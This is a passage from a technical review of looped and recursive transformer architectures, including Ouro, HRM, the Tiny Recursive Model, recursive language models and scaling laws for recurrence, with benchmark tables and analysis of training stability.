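The useful number of loops depended on the task. On the harder ARC questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. More loops apparently helped the model use information in the prompt. It was weaker at recalling facts. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, it scored 38.2% unaided and 49.2% when the prompt included a relevant fact.

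The model could also stop early without a trained halting function. The team compared its predicted probabilities after successive loops and stopped when they barely changed. The model needed 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics, and stopping early didn't significantly lower its score on a conversation test. The hidden states of many tokens settled at a fixed point, as in a deep equilibrium model, but others kept circling, including the hidden state for the number 3 in a math word problem. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge a concern that hidden states will be harder for people to oversee than written reasoning.

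### Ouro

Zhu and colleagues, from ByteDance and several universities, trained their looped models on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many. The models are called Ouro, after the ouroboros, the snake that eats its own tail. Ouro loops its whole stack of layers, with no separate entry or exit layers apart from the conversion between tokens and numbers. The 1.4-billion-parameter version runs 24 layers four times, for an effective depth of 96. The 2.6-billion-parameter version runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192.

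The team began with eight loops, but the training error jumped suddenly several times. They suspected that small disturbances were growing as gradients passed through so many loops, much as in the recurrent networks of the 1990s. After three trillion tokens, they cut the number of loops to four. At the same point, they made the larger model by duplicating the 24 layers.

Ouro's exit rule differs from ACT in that it selects one pass instead of averaging several. After each loop t, a small gate outputs λ_t, the probability of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. Suppose the first three values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6:

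| Loop | Probability of stopping at this loop | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 4 | the remaining 0.16 | 1.00 |

The model stops at the first loop where the cumulative probability reaches a threshold q. With q = 0.5 it would stop after loop 2, and with q = 0.9 after loop 4. To trade accuracy against computation, an operator can change q without retraining the model.

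Without a correction, the gate tends to settle on the last loop because later loops usually predict better. Selecting them gives them more of the training signal, which improves them further. To counter this, the team added a training term that rewards a spread of stopping points. They then froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to judge whether the latest loop had reduced the prediction error by more than about 0.005. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the smaller model scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops and just over 67% with all four. However, Raschka points out that the released code runs all four loops before it selects an output, so stopping early doesn't yet save users any computation.

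Zhu and colleagues compared Ouro with larger models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, which had trained on 36 trillion tokens. These are base models, before any tuning for conversation or long reasoning:

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 71.0% | 71.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 78.9% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
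| MATH500 (competition maths) | 82.4% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 84.8% |

Ouro performs roughly as well as Qwen3 8B with about a third of the parameters. Its large lead on MATH500 is less convincing because the two model families had different training data, and Ouro's last training stages included a lot of mathematics and worked solutions. When the team compared versions tuned for long reasoning on the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, Qwen3 8B scored 66.7% and Ouro scored 50.3%.

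Extra loops helped only up to the number used in training:

| Loop count | Ouro 2.6B on MMLU | Ouro 2.6B, reasoning version, on OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 76.4% |
| 6 | 73.8% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 72.2% | 39.3% |

On long mathematical answers, eight loops did far worse than four. Geiping and colleagues had varied the loop count throughout training, which probably explains why their model worked over a much wider range of loop counts.

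### More knowledge or better use of it

Ouro's results could mean that loops let a model store more facts in the same weights, or that they help it combine the facts it has. Zhu and colleagues tested the two explanations separately with small models and artificial data.

To test storage, the researchers invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, each with attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained models of 1 to 40 million parameters on these biographies and calculated how much information each model had memorised. The models stored about two bits per parameter with either one loop or four. Each person's attributes amount to about 48 bits, so a model with 10 million parameters could hold those of roughly 420,000 people, with or without looping.

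To test the use of knowledge, they set arithmetic problems with nested operations, such as (a × b) + c, where every result wraps around at 23 as hours do at 12. The models had to give the answer immediately, without writing out any steps. All but the last row below involve 12 layer applications:

| Network | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 operations | Up to 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 different layers, run once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
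| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, run six times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |

On the hardest problems, three layers run four times scored 92.2%, while twelve different layers, with four times the layer parameters, scored 34.8%. Both networks apply a layer twelve times, so extra computation can't explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a network with shared weights has fewer possible functions to search through in training, so it finds a repeated procedure sooner. That fits the argument about relearned operations in *The Devil is in the Detail*. But six layers run twice did no better than twelve different layers, and did worse on the middle set. The figures are also the best of three training runs, which can overstate the performance of a network whose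 results vary.

In a further test, models answered questions such as who is the teacher of someone's instructor, with three links per question. Looped models learned this from fewer examples than a model with the same parameters and no loops. Together the experiments are good evidence that, at least in small models, looping improves the use of knowledge but doesn't increase how much is stored. They also fit the results of Geiping and colleagues, whose model gained most in mathematics and did better on science questions when the prompt supplied the relevant fact.

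### What looping saves

Looping reduces the memory needed for weights but not the number of operations. Raschka notes that this applies to both training and use, and that attention's cache of intermediate results is no smaller than in an ordinary network of the same effective depth. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that each loop must wait for the previous one, so the delay per token grows with the number of loops.

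The objection largely holds for Ouro. Four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation per token as one pass through a model with a little over five billion, which is more than Qwen3 4B needs. The larger Ouro needs about as much as a ten-billion-parameter model and competes with one of eight billion. Zhu and colleagues' claim of a two- to threefold efficiency gain therefore applies to parameters, not operations. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) improved Ouro's reasoning with reinforcement learning. Its version of the 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 26.7% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 3.3% for a similarly trained Qwen3 4B, and the paper describes the result as a trade of computation for accuracy.

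Ouro compares better on training compute. Multiplying parameters, loops and tokens suggests that the 1.4-billion-parameter model took less than half the training compute of Qwen3 4B, because it saw about a fifth as many tokens. But the two models' training data differed so much that it is hard to say how much of the reduction is due to the loops.

The cache is an easier problem. The team could keep only the last loop's entries while Ouro generated its answer, which cut the cache to a quarter of its size. The GSM8K score went from 78.9% to 78.85%, and the MATH500 score fell by two points. Keeping only the first loop's entries lowered the GSM8K score to 18.7%. While the model processed the prompt, any sharing between loops lowered the GSM8K score by more than ten points.

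Saving memory can also be useful on its own. A phone may be able to do more arithmetic but not store more weights. In large clusters, processors have to keep exchanging information about the weights. Geiping and colleagues found that a model with few weights and a lot of arithmetic per weight let them use a simpler training set-up with less communication.

Looping would speed up progress more broadly if it gave better results for the same number of operations. The nested arithmetic shows that it can on a task made of repeated steps. For ordinary text, Raschka discusses Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design in which a small router decides how many passes each token gets. At equal training compute, the standard transformer performed better at the smallest size, 135 million parameters. The looped design caught up at larger sizes and often did better, mainly when training compute was low. At the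 highest compute level, the gap nearly closed in several comparisons. Part of the looped design's advantage came from skipping passes on some tokens, which left compute for more training text. These models were all far smaller than frontier systems, as were those Zhu and colleagues used to study how performance depends on model size and loop count.

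## Small recursive models and models that call themselves, 2025 to 2026

The looped networks that drew the most public attention in 2025 had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the smallest Ouro model and could not write text. They solved grid puzzles, including those of ARC-AGI, a test in which each task shows two or three examples of a change to a coloured grid and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented the first of these networks as a possible step towards general-purpose reasoning.

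### Two modules at different speeds

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters. It takes in all the cells of a puzzle at once and outputs them all at once, whereas a language model writes its answer token by token. Between input and output, it alternates between two small transformers, a fast module and a slow one. The fast module updates its state twice, then the slow module updates once from the result. This cycle runs twice, for a total of six module calls.

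The state of a recurrent network often settles early, so further steps change nothing. HRM addresses this by running its two modules at different speeds. Each slow update changes the conditions under which the fast module works, so the fast state has to settle again.

HRM is trained with a shortcut based on deep equilibrium models. In the earlier example, z = 0.5z + x, the exact effect of x on the settled state was 2, the sum of the series 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … Each term is the effect of x through one more pass of the loop. HRM keeps only the first term, 1, by backpropagating through just the last update of each module. This keeps memory use constant but makes the correction to the weights approximate.

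After the six calls, the training program compares the answer with the correct one, adjusts the weights and starts another round from the network's current states. This is called deep supervision. HRM runs up to 16 rounds, for an effective depth of 384 layers, and no correction passes from one round back to the previous one. A learned stopping rule saves time in training, but in testing HRM runs all 16 rounds.

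Wang and colleagues trained one HRM on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 55.0% of new ones. Another, trained on 1,000 mazes, found the shortest route in 74.5% of new mazes. An ordinary transformer of the same size and the large language models they tested solved none of either. But the language models were not trained on the 1,000 examples, so comparing them with HRM is weak evidence about which design is better. The "nearly perfect" Sudoku performance in the paper's abstract comes from a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

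### ARC Prize takes HRM apart

HRM also scored about 41% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI, checked this result on 100 hidden tasks and measured 32%, which it called impressive for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported what happened when its researchers changed one part of the system at a time:

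| Change | Effect on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with one ordinary transformer of equal size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow two rounds instead of one | Up 13 points |
| Allow eight rounds instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train with 16 rounds instead of one, but test with one | Up more than 15 points |
| Train only on the 400 tasks used for testing | Falls from 41% to 31% |
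| Make 30 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

The two-speed design, which gave HRM its name, contributed little. The gains came mostly from the repeated rounds, and using them in training helped more than using them in testing. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that simpler recurrent transformers also corrected their answers steadily over 16 rounds, while an ordinary transformer did not improve.

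The fifth row of the table is the most informative about what HRM had learned. Each ARC task comes with solved examples, and HRM trains on the examples from the tasks it will be tested on, though not on the answers it has to give. During the test it receives only the new grid and an identification number for the task, not the examples, so it must already have learned which rule goes with that number. ARC Prize points out that HRM therefore can't attempt a task whose number was not in its training data. It would need another training run, whereas a person can work out a new task's rule on the spot. Training on the test tasks' examples also made the small model fairly expensive, at $1.48 per task on ARC-AGI-1.

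### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified HRM at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal. She argued that the two states need no analogy with the brain. One is the current answer, and the other is working memory. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) holds three things: the question x, the answer so far y, and a latent state z. A single two-layer network updates both y and z:

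1. Update the working memory six times: z ← net(x + y + z).
2. Update the answer once: y ← net(y + z).
3. Do steps 1 and 2 three times in all, tracking gradients only the last time.
4. Convert y into a grid, compare it with the correct grid and adjust the weights.
5. Keep y and z and return to step 1, for up to 16 rounds.

The same weights can do both jobs because only step 1 includes x. One round calls a two-layer network 21 times, so its effective depth is 42, and 16 rounds bring it to 672.

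TRM also drops HRM's training shortcut, which is valid only if the state has settled. Jolicoeur-Martineau noted that HRM applies it after four module calls, when the state is still changing. TRM instead backpropagates through all seven calls of the last pass. Restoring the shortcut lowered TRM's Sudoku score from 87.4% to 56.5%, the largest drop in her main set of ablations.

She trained on 1,000 Sudokus, with 1,000 reshuffled copies of each, and on 1,000 mazes, each in eight orientations. For ARC, she made 1,000 copies of each task by rotating, shifting and recolouring the grids, and chose the final answers by a vote across the copies. The Sudoku model trained in less than 36 hours on one graphics processor.

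| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 or 19 million | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
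| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | – | – | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7% | 16.0% |

ARC Prize gave the TRM paper its top paper award for 2025. TRM had beaten several well-known language models on ARC, but not the best one at the time, and a custom system built on Grok 4 had already scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. Language models have since scored much higher. *Claude Opus 5*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in July 2026, reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

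### From puzzles to general capability

No single trained network produced a whole row of results across the table's four tests, because each family of puzzles had its own training run. The best design also differed between puzzles. Removing attention added almost 13 points on Sudoku but reduced the maze score to zero. A language model, by contrast, uses one set of weights for all these tasks and everything else it does.

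TRM also inherited HRM's dependence on task numbers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that replacing the correct task number with a blank or random one cut a released version's accuracy to zero. Voting across 1,000 altered copies accounted for almost 11 points of its score. The model reached most of its accuracy after the first recursion step, so at test time it reasoned much less deeply than its effective depth suggests.

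On Sudoku, more rounds at test time do improve accuracy. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained a variant that solved 85.1% of puzzles after 8 rounds, 91.2% after 16 and 96.7% after 64. Solving a hard Sudoku takes many dependent steps, whereas Wang and colleagues observed that ARC solutions usually need only a few changes to the grid. The benefit of extra loops therefore depends heavily on the task, as it did in looped language models.

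The variant by Glass and colleagues also helps to explain why two states had worked better than one. Jolicoeur-Martineau had found that using a single state lowered TRM's Sudoku score to 71.9%. Glass and colleagues also used one state, but made each number in it a running average of the network's outputs, some changing quickly and others slowly, and read the answer only from the slow half. With the same parameter count and compute as TRM, the variant reached 92.1% at its best checkpoint, compared with 88.3% for their TRM. Without the averaging, it fitted the training puzzles almost perfectly but ended at 55.0% on new ones. The slow state in HRM and TRM therefore probably helped by limiting memorisation, which does not require separating planning from detail.

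Memorisation may also explain why larger versions did worse. Doubling TRM's layers from two to four, with fewer recursions to keep the compute similar, lowered its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspected that 1,000 puzzles were too few for the bigger network. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a 27-million-parameter TRM scored 0% on both Sudoku and mazes.

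Their own attractor model keeps TRM's y and z but solves for their fixed point, as a deep equilibrium model does. It improved with size:

| Attractor model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| 27 million parameters | 91.4% | 93.1% |

The collapse is not inevitable, but the result is weaker evidence that size helps than it appears. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad compare their model with the 74.7% version of TRM, not the 87.4% one, and at TRM's size their model did worse than either version. The maze comparison has also changed, because Glass and colleagues found a mistake in how TRM's code made extra mazes. A maze can have several shortest routes, and the dataset uses a fixed rule to choose one. Rotating a maze together with its route can produce a route that breaks the rule, so the training data contradicted the test. After they recomputed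 the routes, TRM reached 94.5% with about seven million parameters, slightly above the attractor model with 27 million.

A bigger network can help when the task offers more to learn from. Glass and colleagues cite the Universal Reasoning Model, a looped transformer with twice as many layers as TRM and twice as much training. It scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2 with one attempt per task, while Glass and colleagues' own variant scored 50.0% and 8.3% with two attempts. They also list a version of TRM that solved 98.75% of the hard Sudokus by running many randomly disturbed attempts in parallel and picking the most promising one.

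Other scores in this literature are less stable than a single percentage suggests. When Glass and colleagues retrained TRM on Sudoku, its accuracy on new puzzles fell from 88.3% at the best checkpoint to 77.3% at the end of training, while accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising. They chose the best checkpoint using part of the test set, which slightly inflates the 88.3% figure.

These experiments are good evidence that a tiny looped network can learn a fixed procedure from little original data if the puzzle's symmetries allow many altered but equivalent copies. Language has no comparable supply of equivalent copies, and a general model can't be retrained for each new kind of question. The experiments provide no direct evidence that the approach that scored 87% on Sudoku would lead to general reasoning.

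### Language models that call themselves

Unlike small recursive models, recursive language models get their recursion from the program around the network. This program lets the network, which can be an ordinary transformer with unchanged weights, start copies of itself to work on parts of a problem.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) designed the method for inputs too long for a model to process at once or use reliably. The program stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The root model, at the top of the tree of calls, receives only the input's length, a short opening passage and instructions for reaching the rest. It writes code, the session runs it, and the model receives a shortened version of the code's output. The code can also call the model on any piece of the input, including inside a loop. The process ends when the code stores a final answer.

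Suppose the input is 3,000 questions from several hundred users, and the task is to list every pair of users who have both asked about a place. An illustrative call tree might look like this:

| Level | Input | Work | Result passed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root, 1 call | Size of the text and its first lines | Cuts the text into 3 blocks and calls itself on each | The final list of pairs |
| Children, 3 calls | 1,000 questions each, stored in a new session | Cut each block into 10 slices, call the model on each and merge the results | Users found in the block |
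| Grandchildren, 30 calls | 100 questions each, read in full | Decide which questions are about a place | Users found in the slice |

If 100 users qualify, a few lines of code at the root turn their names into 4,950 pairs, so the model doesn't have to write out the pairs itself. The model has read all 3,000 questions, but never more than 100 in one call. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such a process as a stack, in which each call works in its own context and returns only its answer to the call that started it.

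Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 at the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls below it. At depth 0, the model can use the Python session but can't call itself. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths its children get sessions of their own. Each cell gives the score and the average cost per task:

| System | Questions about code | Search in 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
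|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0%, $0.13 | 0.0%, input too long | 44.0%, $0.14 | 0.1%, $0.16 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0%, $0.18 | 88.0%, $0.44 | 36.0%, $0.37 | 43.9%, $0.69 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0%, $0.11 | 91.3%, $0.99 | 56.0%, $0.43 | 58.0%, $0.33 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0%, $0.15 | 92.0%, $0.55 | 56.5%, $1.10 | 65.5%, $0.33 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0%, $0.15 | 92.0%, $0.51 | 58.0%, $0.51 | 76.0%, $0.39 |

OOLONG requires a judgement about almost every line of the input. OOLONG-Pairs requires finding pairs of users, as in the example, and both missing and wrong pairs lower the score.

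In the first two columns, most of the gain comes from keeping the text outside the model's context, without recursion. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0% on the document search when the documents were in a file. Recursion matters when the model has to interpret every part of a long text. On OOLONG-Pairs, OpenCode with a file scored 4.8%, while the recursive system scored 43.9% without self-calls and 76.0% at depth 3.

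Average costs ranged from slightly less than GPT-5 alone on the code questions at depth 1 to almost eight times as much on OOLONG at depth 2. Costs varied far more between individual runs. The OOLONG runs at depth 2 had a mean cost of $1.10 and a standard deviation of $3.25, because a few runs kept making calls without finding an answer. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also found redundant calls, long delays and very high token use.

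Deeper recursion helps only if the model writes reliable code. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model that made more syntax errors than GPT-5, the OOLONG score fell from 48.0% at depth 1 to 26.0% at depth 2, since each child call could make the same kinds of mistake as its parent. Results also depend on how the problem is split. On a test of long reasoning, depth-1 recursion raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints on how to split the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0%.

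Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 recorded runs of a larger model. The small model's scores on the four tasks in the table rose by a median of 28%, although it was trained on unrelated tasks. It also ran more than three times faster because it made fewer mistakes. Developers can therefore train a model to delegate better without adding a loop to its layers.

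## Looped transformers at large scale, 2026

By the end of 2025, looped language models could match ordinary ones with two or three times as many parameters, but they needed extra computation to do so. It remained unclear what advantage looping offers when both kinds of model use the same amount of computation. Work in 2026 suggests that the benefit depends on whether a developer is short of computing power or memory.

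### The value of a loop at equal compute

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) gave every model in their main experiment an effective depth of 20 layers and varied the number of distinct layers. The looped models had two entry layers, two exit layers and a shared block of eight, four or two layers that ran two, four or eight times, respectively. Models of the same width therefore did almost the same arithmetic per token and, on a fixed training budget, trained on almost the same amount of text. The team trained 116 models on six budgets, the largest nearly 50 times the smallest.

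They then fitted one formula to all the results:

L = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. D is the number of training tokens, N_once is the number of parameters in layers that run once, N_rec is the number in the shared block, and r is the loop count. E, A, B, α and β are constants, as in earlier scaling laws for ordinary models. The new constant is the exponent φ, which would be 1 if running a block four times helped as much as having four different blocks, and 0 if the extra runs added nothing. The best-fit value of φ was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

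To convert loops into parameters, take an ordinary model with a billion parameters in 20 layers, or 50 million per layer. With four loops, the looped version stores eight layers, or 400 million parameters. (The paper's own figure of 410 million includes a small layer that feeds the input back in.) Since 4^0.46 is about 1.89, the four shared layers count as 7.6. Adding the four layers that run once gives 11.6 layers, or about 580 million parameters. The same calculation works for the other loop counts:

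| Loop count | Layers stored | Parameters stored | Ordinary model with the same loss | Ordinary model with the same training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,000 million | 1,000 million | 1,000 million |
| 2 | 12 | 600 million | 750 million | 1,000 million |
| 4 | 8 | 400 million | 580 million | 1,000 million |
| 8 | 6 | 300 million | 460 million | 1,000 million |

A model with four loops uses as much compute as an ordinary billion-parameter model but performs like an ordinary model with 580 million parameters. Training the smaller ordinary model on the same text would take a little under 60% of the compute. Returns also shrink as loops are added. The paper's summary that each recurrence is worth roughly half a block is about right for four loops, but with eight loops each run of the block is worth only a third of a block.

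At the largest of the six compute budgets, the best models with two, four and eight loops had losses 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09 higher than the best ordinary model, which means they gave the correct next token about 3%, 5% and 9% less probability on average. The gap did not close with scale. When the team trained one pair of models with about 20 times more compute, the four-loop model's loss was still 0.06 higher than the ordinary model's. Even that run used only a tiny fraction of the compute used to train frontier models.

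The loss on ordinary text may understate how much looping helps with particular skills. When Schwethelm and colleagues refitted the formula to specific tasks, φ rose to 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for reading comprehension. Their results on maths word problems and simple reasoning tasks, where earlier looped models had gained most, were too noisy to fit, so the study doesn't settle whether looping improves reasoning enough to justify the extra compute.

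φ also depends on how a looped model is designed and trained. Truncated backpropagation, the shortcut that Geiping and colleagues used to save memory, lowered φ from 0.45 to 0.38 in a comparison on the four smaller budgets. Each loop contributed less, but the loss still fell because the shortcut cut training compute per token by about 30%, which left room for more text. Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel copies of the hidden state from loop to loop and mix them with learned weights, raised φ to 0.65. At that value, the four-loop model in the example would be worth about 690 million parameters. However, the ordinary models in this comparison had no hyperconnections, which might have helped them too.

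### When the number of parameters is fixed

A developer building for a phone may have no room for more weights, but can instead loop the layers or train the same small network on more text. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Parcae*, using a looped transformer of the same name that repeats the middle third of its layers. They fixed the parameter count and the training compute, then varied the balance between loops and text.

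The best loop count grew roughly as compute to the power 0.40, and the best amount of text as compute to the power 0.78. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much text. (The product is more than ten because only part of the network loops and training skips some of the backward passes.) The table compares the looped models with unlooped ones that spent all their compute on text. Core is a combined score on a set of standard tests:

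| Parameters | Training operations | Best loop count | Core score, looped | Core score, unlooped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| 140 million | 16 × 10¹⁸ | 8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| 140 million | 64 × 10¹⁸ | 10 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| 370 million | 32 × 10¹⁸ | 4 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| 370 million | 128 × 10¹⁸ | 6 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

Looped models did worse than unlooped ones at most of the smaller budgets but better at the largest, presumably because the unlooped models had by then trained on so much text for their size that more helped little.

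These results are compatible with φ = 0.46. Prairie and colleagues excluded larger models from the start, and a larger model wins in the iso-depth comparison. In their most striking result, a 770-million-parameter Parcae almost matched a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer on Core (25.1 against 25.5), but this too saved only parameters. Parcae runs a third of its layers eight times, which more than triples its arithmetic per token, so the smaller model used more arithmetic per token than the larger one.

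Extra loops also take up more memory once a model is in use. Schwethelm and colleagues calculated how many 4,000-token conversations a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory could handle at once with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The ordinary version could handle 105. Increasing the number of passes through the shared block to eight, without removing layers, cut this to 16, because every pass adds to attention's cache. Sharing layers while keeping the depth at 20 reduced the weights from 2.55 to 0.98 gigabytes, but the chip could still handle only 108 conversations. At that size, the cache takes up most of the memory on a busy server, so smaller weights barely help there, though they help more on a device with one user.

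### Why more loops can make a model worse

A looped model can fail during training, when its hidden state grows out of control, or afterwards, when someone runs it for more loops than it was trained on. Prairie and colleagues analysed the training failure by writing one pass as

h_(t+1) = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)

where h is the hidden state, e is the encoded input and R stands for everything the transformer layers add. Without R, each pass multiplies the old state by A, so a factor above 1 makes it explode, as in the recurrent networks of the 1990s. Earlier looped transformers either fixed A at exactly 1 or let training choose it freely, and the runs that failed had learned values of 1 or more.

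Parcae calculates each factor as exp(−Δ exp(a)), where a is a learned number and Δ is a positive step size, so the factor always lies between 0 and 1. With a = 0 and Δ = 0.5, for example, it is 0.61. In tests at five learning rates, the unmodified design trained successfully only at the lowest, a version with extra normalisation at the lowest two, and Parcae at all five. Parcae also normalises the input e, which prevented sudden jumps in the loss late in training. It draws a separate loop count for each piece of text instead of one for a whole batch.

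A stable model still gains little from loops beyond those it was trained on. Parcae's loss fell as the loop count rose, then levelled off near the average count used in training. Ouro got worse past that point. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, investigated why, using a one-layer network trained with four loops to add four-digit numbers. When the network normalised only the input to each operation, the state kept growing in later loops and accuracy collapsed. When it normalised the result as well, the state stayed bounded but settled on values that gave wrong answers.

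Their remedy, STARS, trains with random loop counts and adds a penalty based on how strongly another pass would amplify a small disturbance in the state. If the amplification factor is below 1 near a fixed point, disturbances die out and the state settles. Calculating the factor exactly would take too much computation, so the program estimates it by following one direction of change through the block. On the GSM8K maths test, the accuracy of the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro fell by 20.47% from its peak when it ran for eight loops. STARS reduced the fall to 8.26% and raised the peak by 4.01%.

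In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) dispute that growth of the state is the main cause. They removed the normalisation step between loops from the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro and asked it yes-or-no questions about logic circuits. At four loops, its accuracy fell from 64.2% to zero because it no longer gave either of the permitted answers. Yet the state never much more than doubled in size.

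The team then trained small networks from scratch, 16 for each design. Those without the normalisation step did at least as well as those with it, and did better when run for more loops than in training. A mismatch between training and use had apparently hurt Ouro. The last layers learn to process the kinds of state that training produces, and any change to the loop can produce kinds they were not trained on. Retraining the output layer of the altered small networks recovered only a third of the lost accuracy, but retraining it together with the last layer of the block recovered all of it.

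The two explanations can both be right, since a growing state can produce unfamiliar values. The evidence for the mismatch is cleaner because the small networks differed only in the normalisation step, but they had 19 million parameters and solved artificial tasks. In either case, developers can't expect to make a finished model more capable by raising its loop count. They have to spend training compute on the additional depth.

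### Loop placement, input injection and state design

Looped models also differ in which layers they repeat and what each pass receives. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, changed these choices one at a time. Their looped models stored 28 layers and 730 million parameters, had an effective depth of 112 and trained on 336 billion tokens. One design, like Ouro, ran all 28 layers four times. Another, like the model by Geiping and colleagues, ran only the middle 12 layers, eight times. The last column shows an ordinary model with the same depth and training text but 2.9 billion parameters:

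| Test | All layers looped | Middle layers looped | Middle looped, input fed back | As before, with two states | 112 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 20.8% | 32.8% | 29.2% | 22.0% | 47.6% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 55.0% | 62.0% | 59.5% | 57.3% | 64.2% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 45.8% | 48.3% | 54.9% | 55.1% | 55.9% |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 29.9% | 28.7% | 34.2% | 35.4% | 42.1% |
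| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 28.5% | 28.6% | 29.4% | 30.2% | 38.8% |

Looping only the middle layers helped most in mathematics. Input injection, which feeds the encoded text into the block again on every pass, helped with programming and with problems that include worked examples, but slightly hurt mathematics. Huang and colleagues suggest it may keep pulling the state back towards the original question when the calculation needs to move on. Neither using two alternating states, an idea borrowed from the puzzle-solving networks HRM and TRM, nor starting from random numbers consistently helped. The team trained each design only once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

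How much a model needs input injection seems to depend on the rest of the design. The middle-looped model above trained well without it, but leaving it out of one of Schwethelm and colleagues' models raised the loss from 2.8 to 7.4. Simply adding the input to the state worked almost as well as their learned injection method.

None of the looped designs matched the 112 different layers, even in mathematics. The gap narrowed when Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Here each layer had 25 experts and used two per token. Both models below did about the same amount of arithmetic in training and use, and both trained on 500 billion tokens:

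| Test | 112 different layers, 32 billion parameters | Middle layers looped, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 56.8% | 59.7% |
| MATH500 | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1% | 66.8% |
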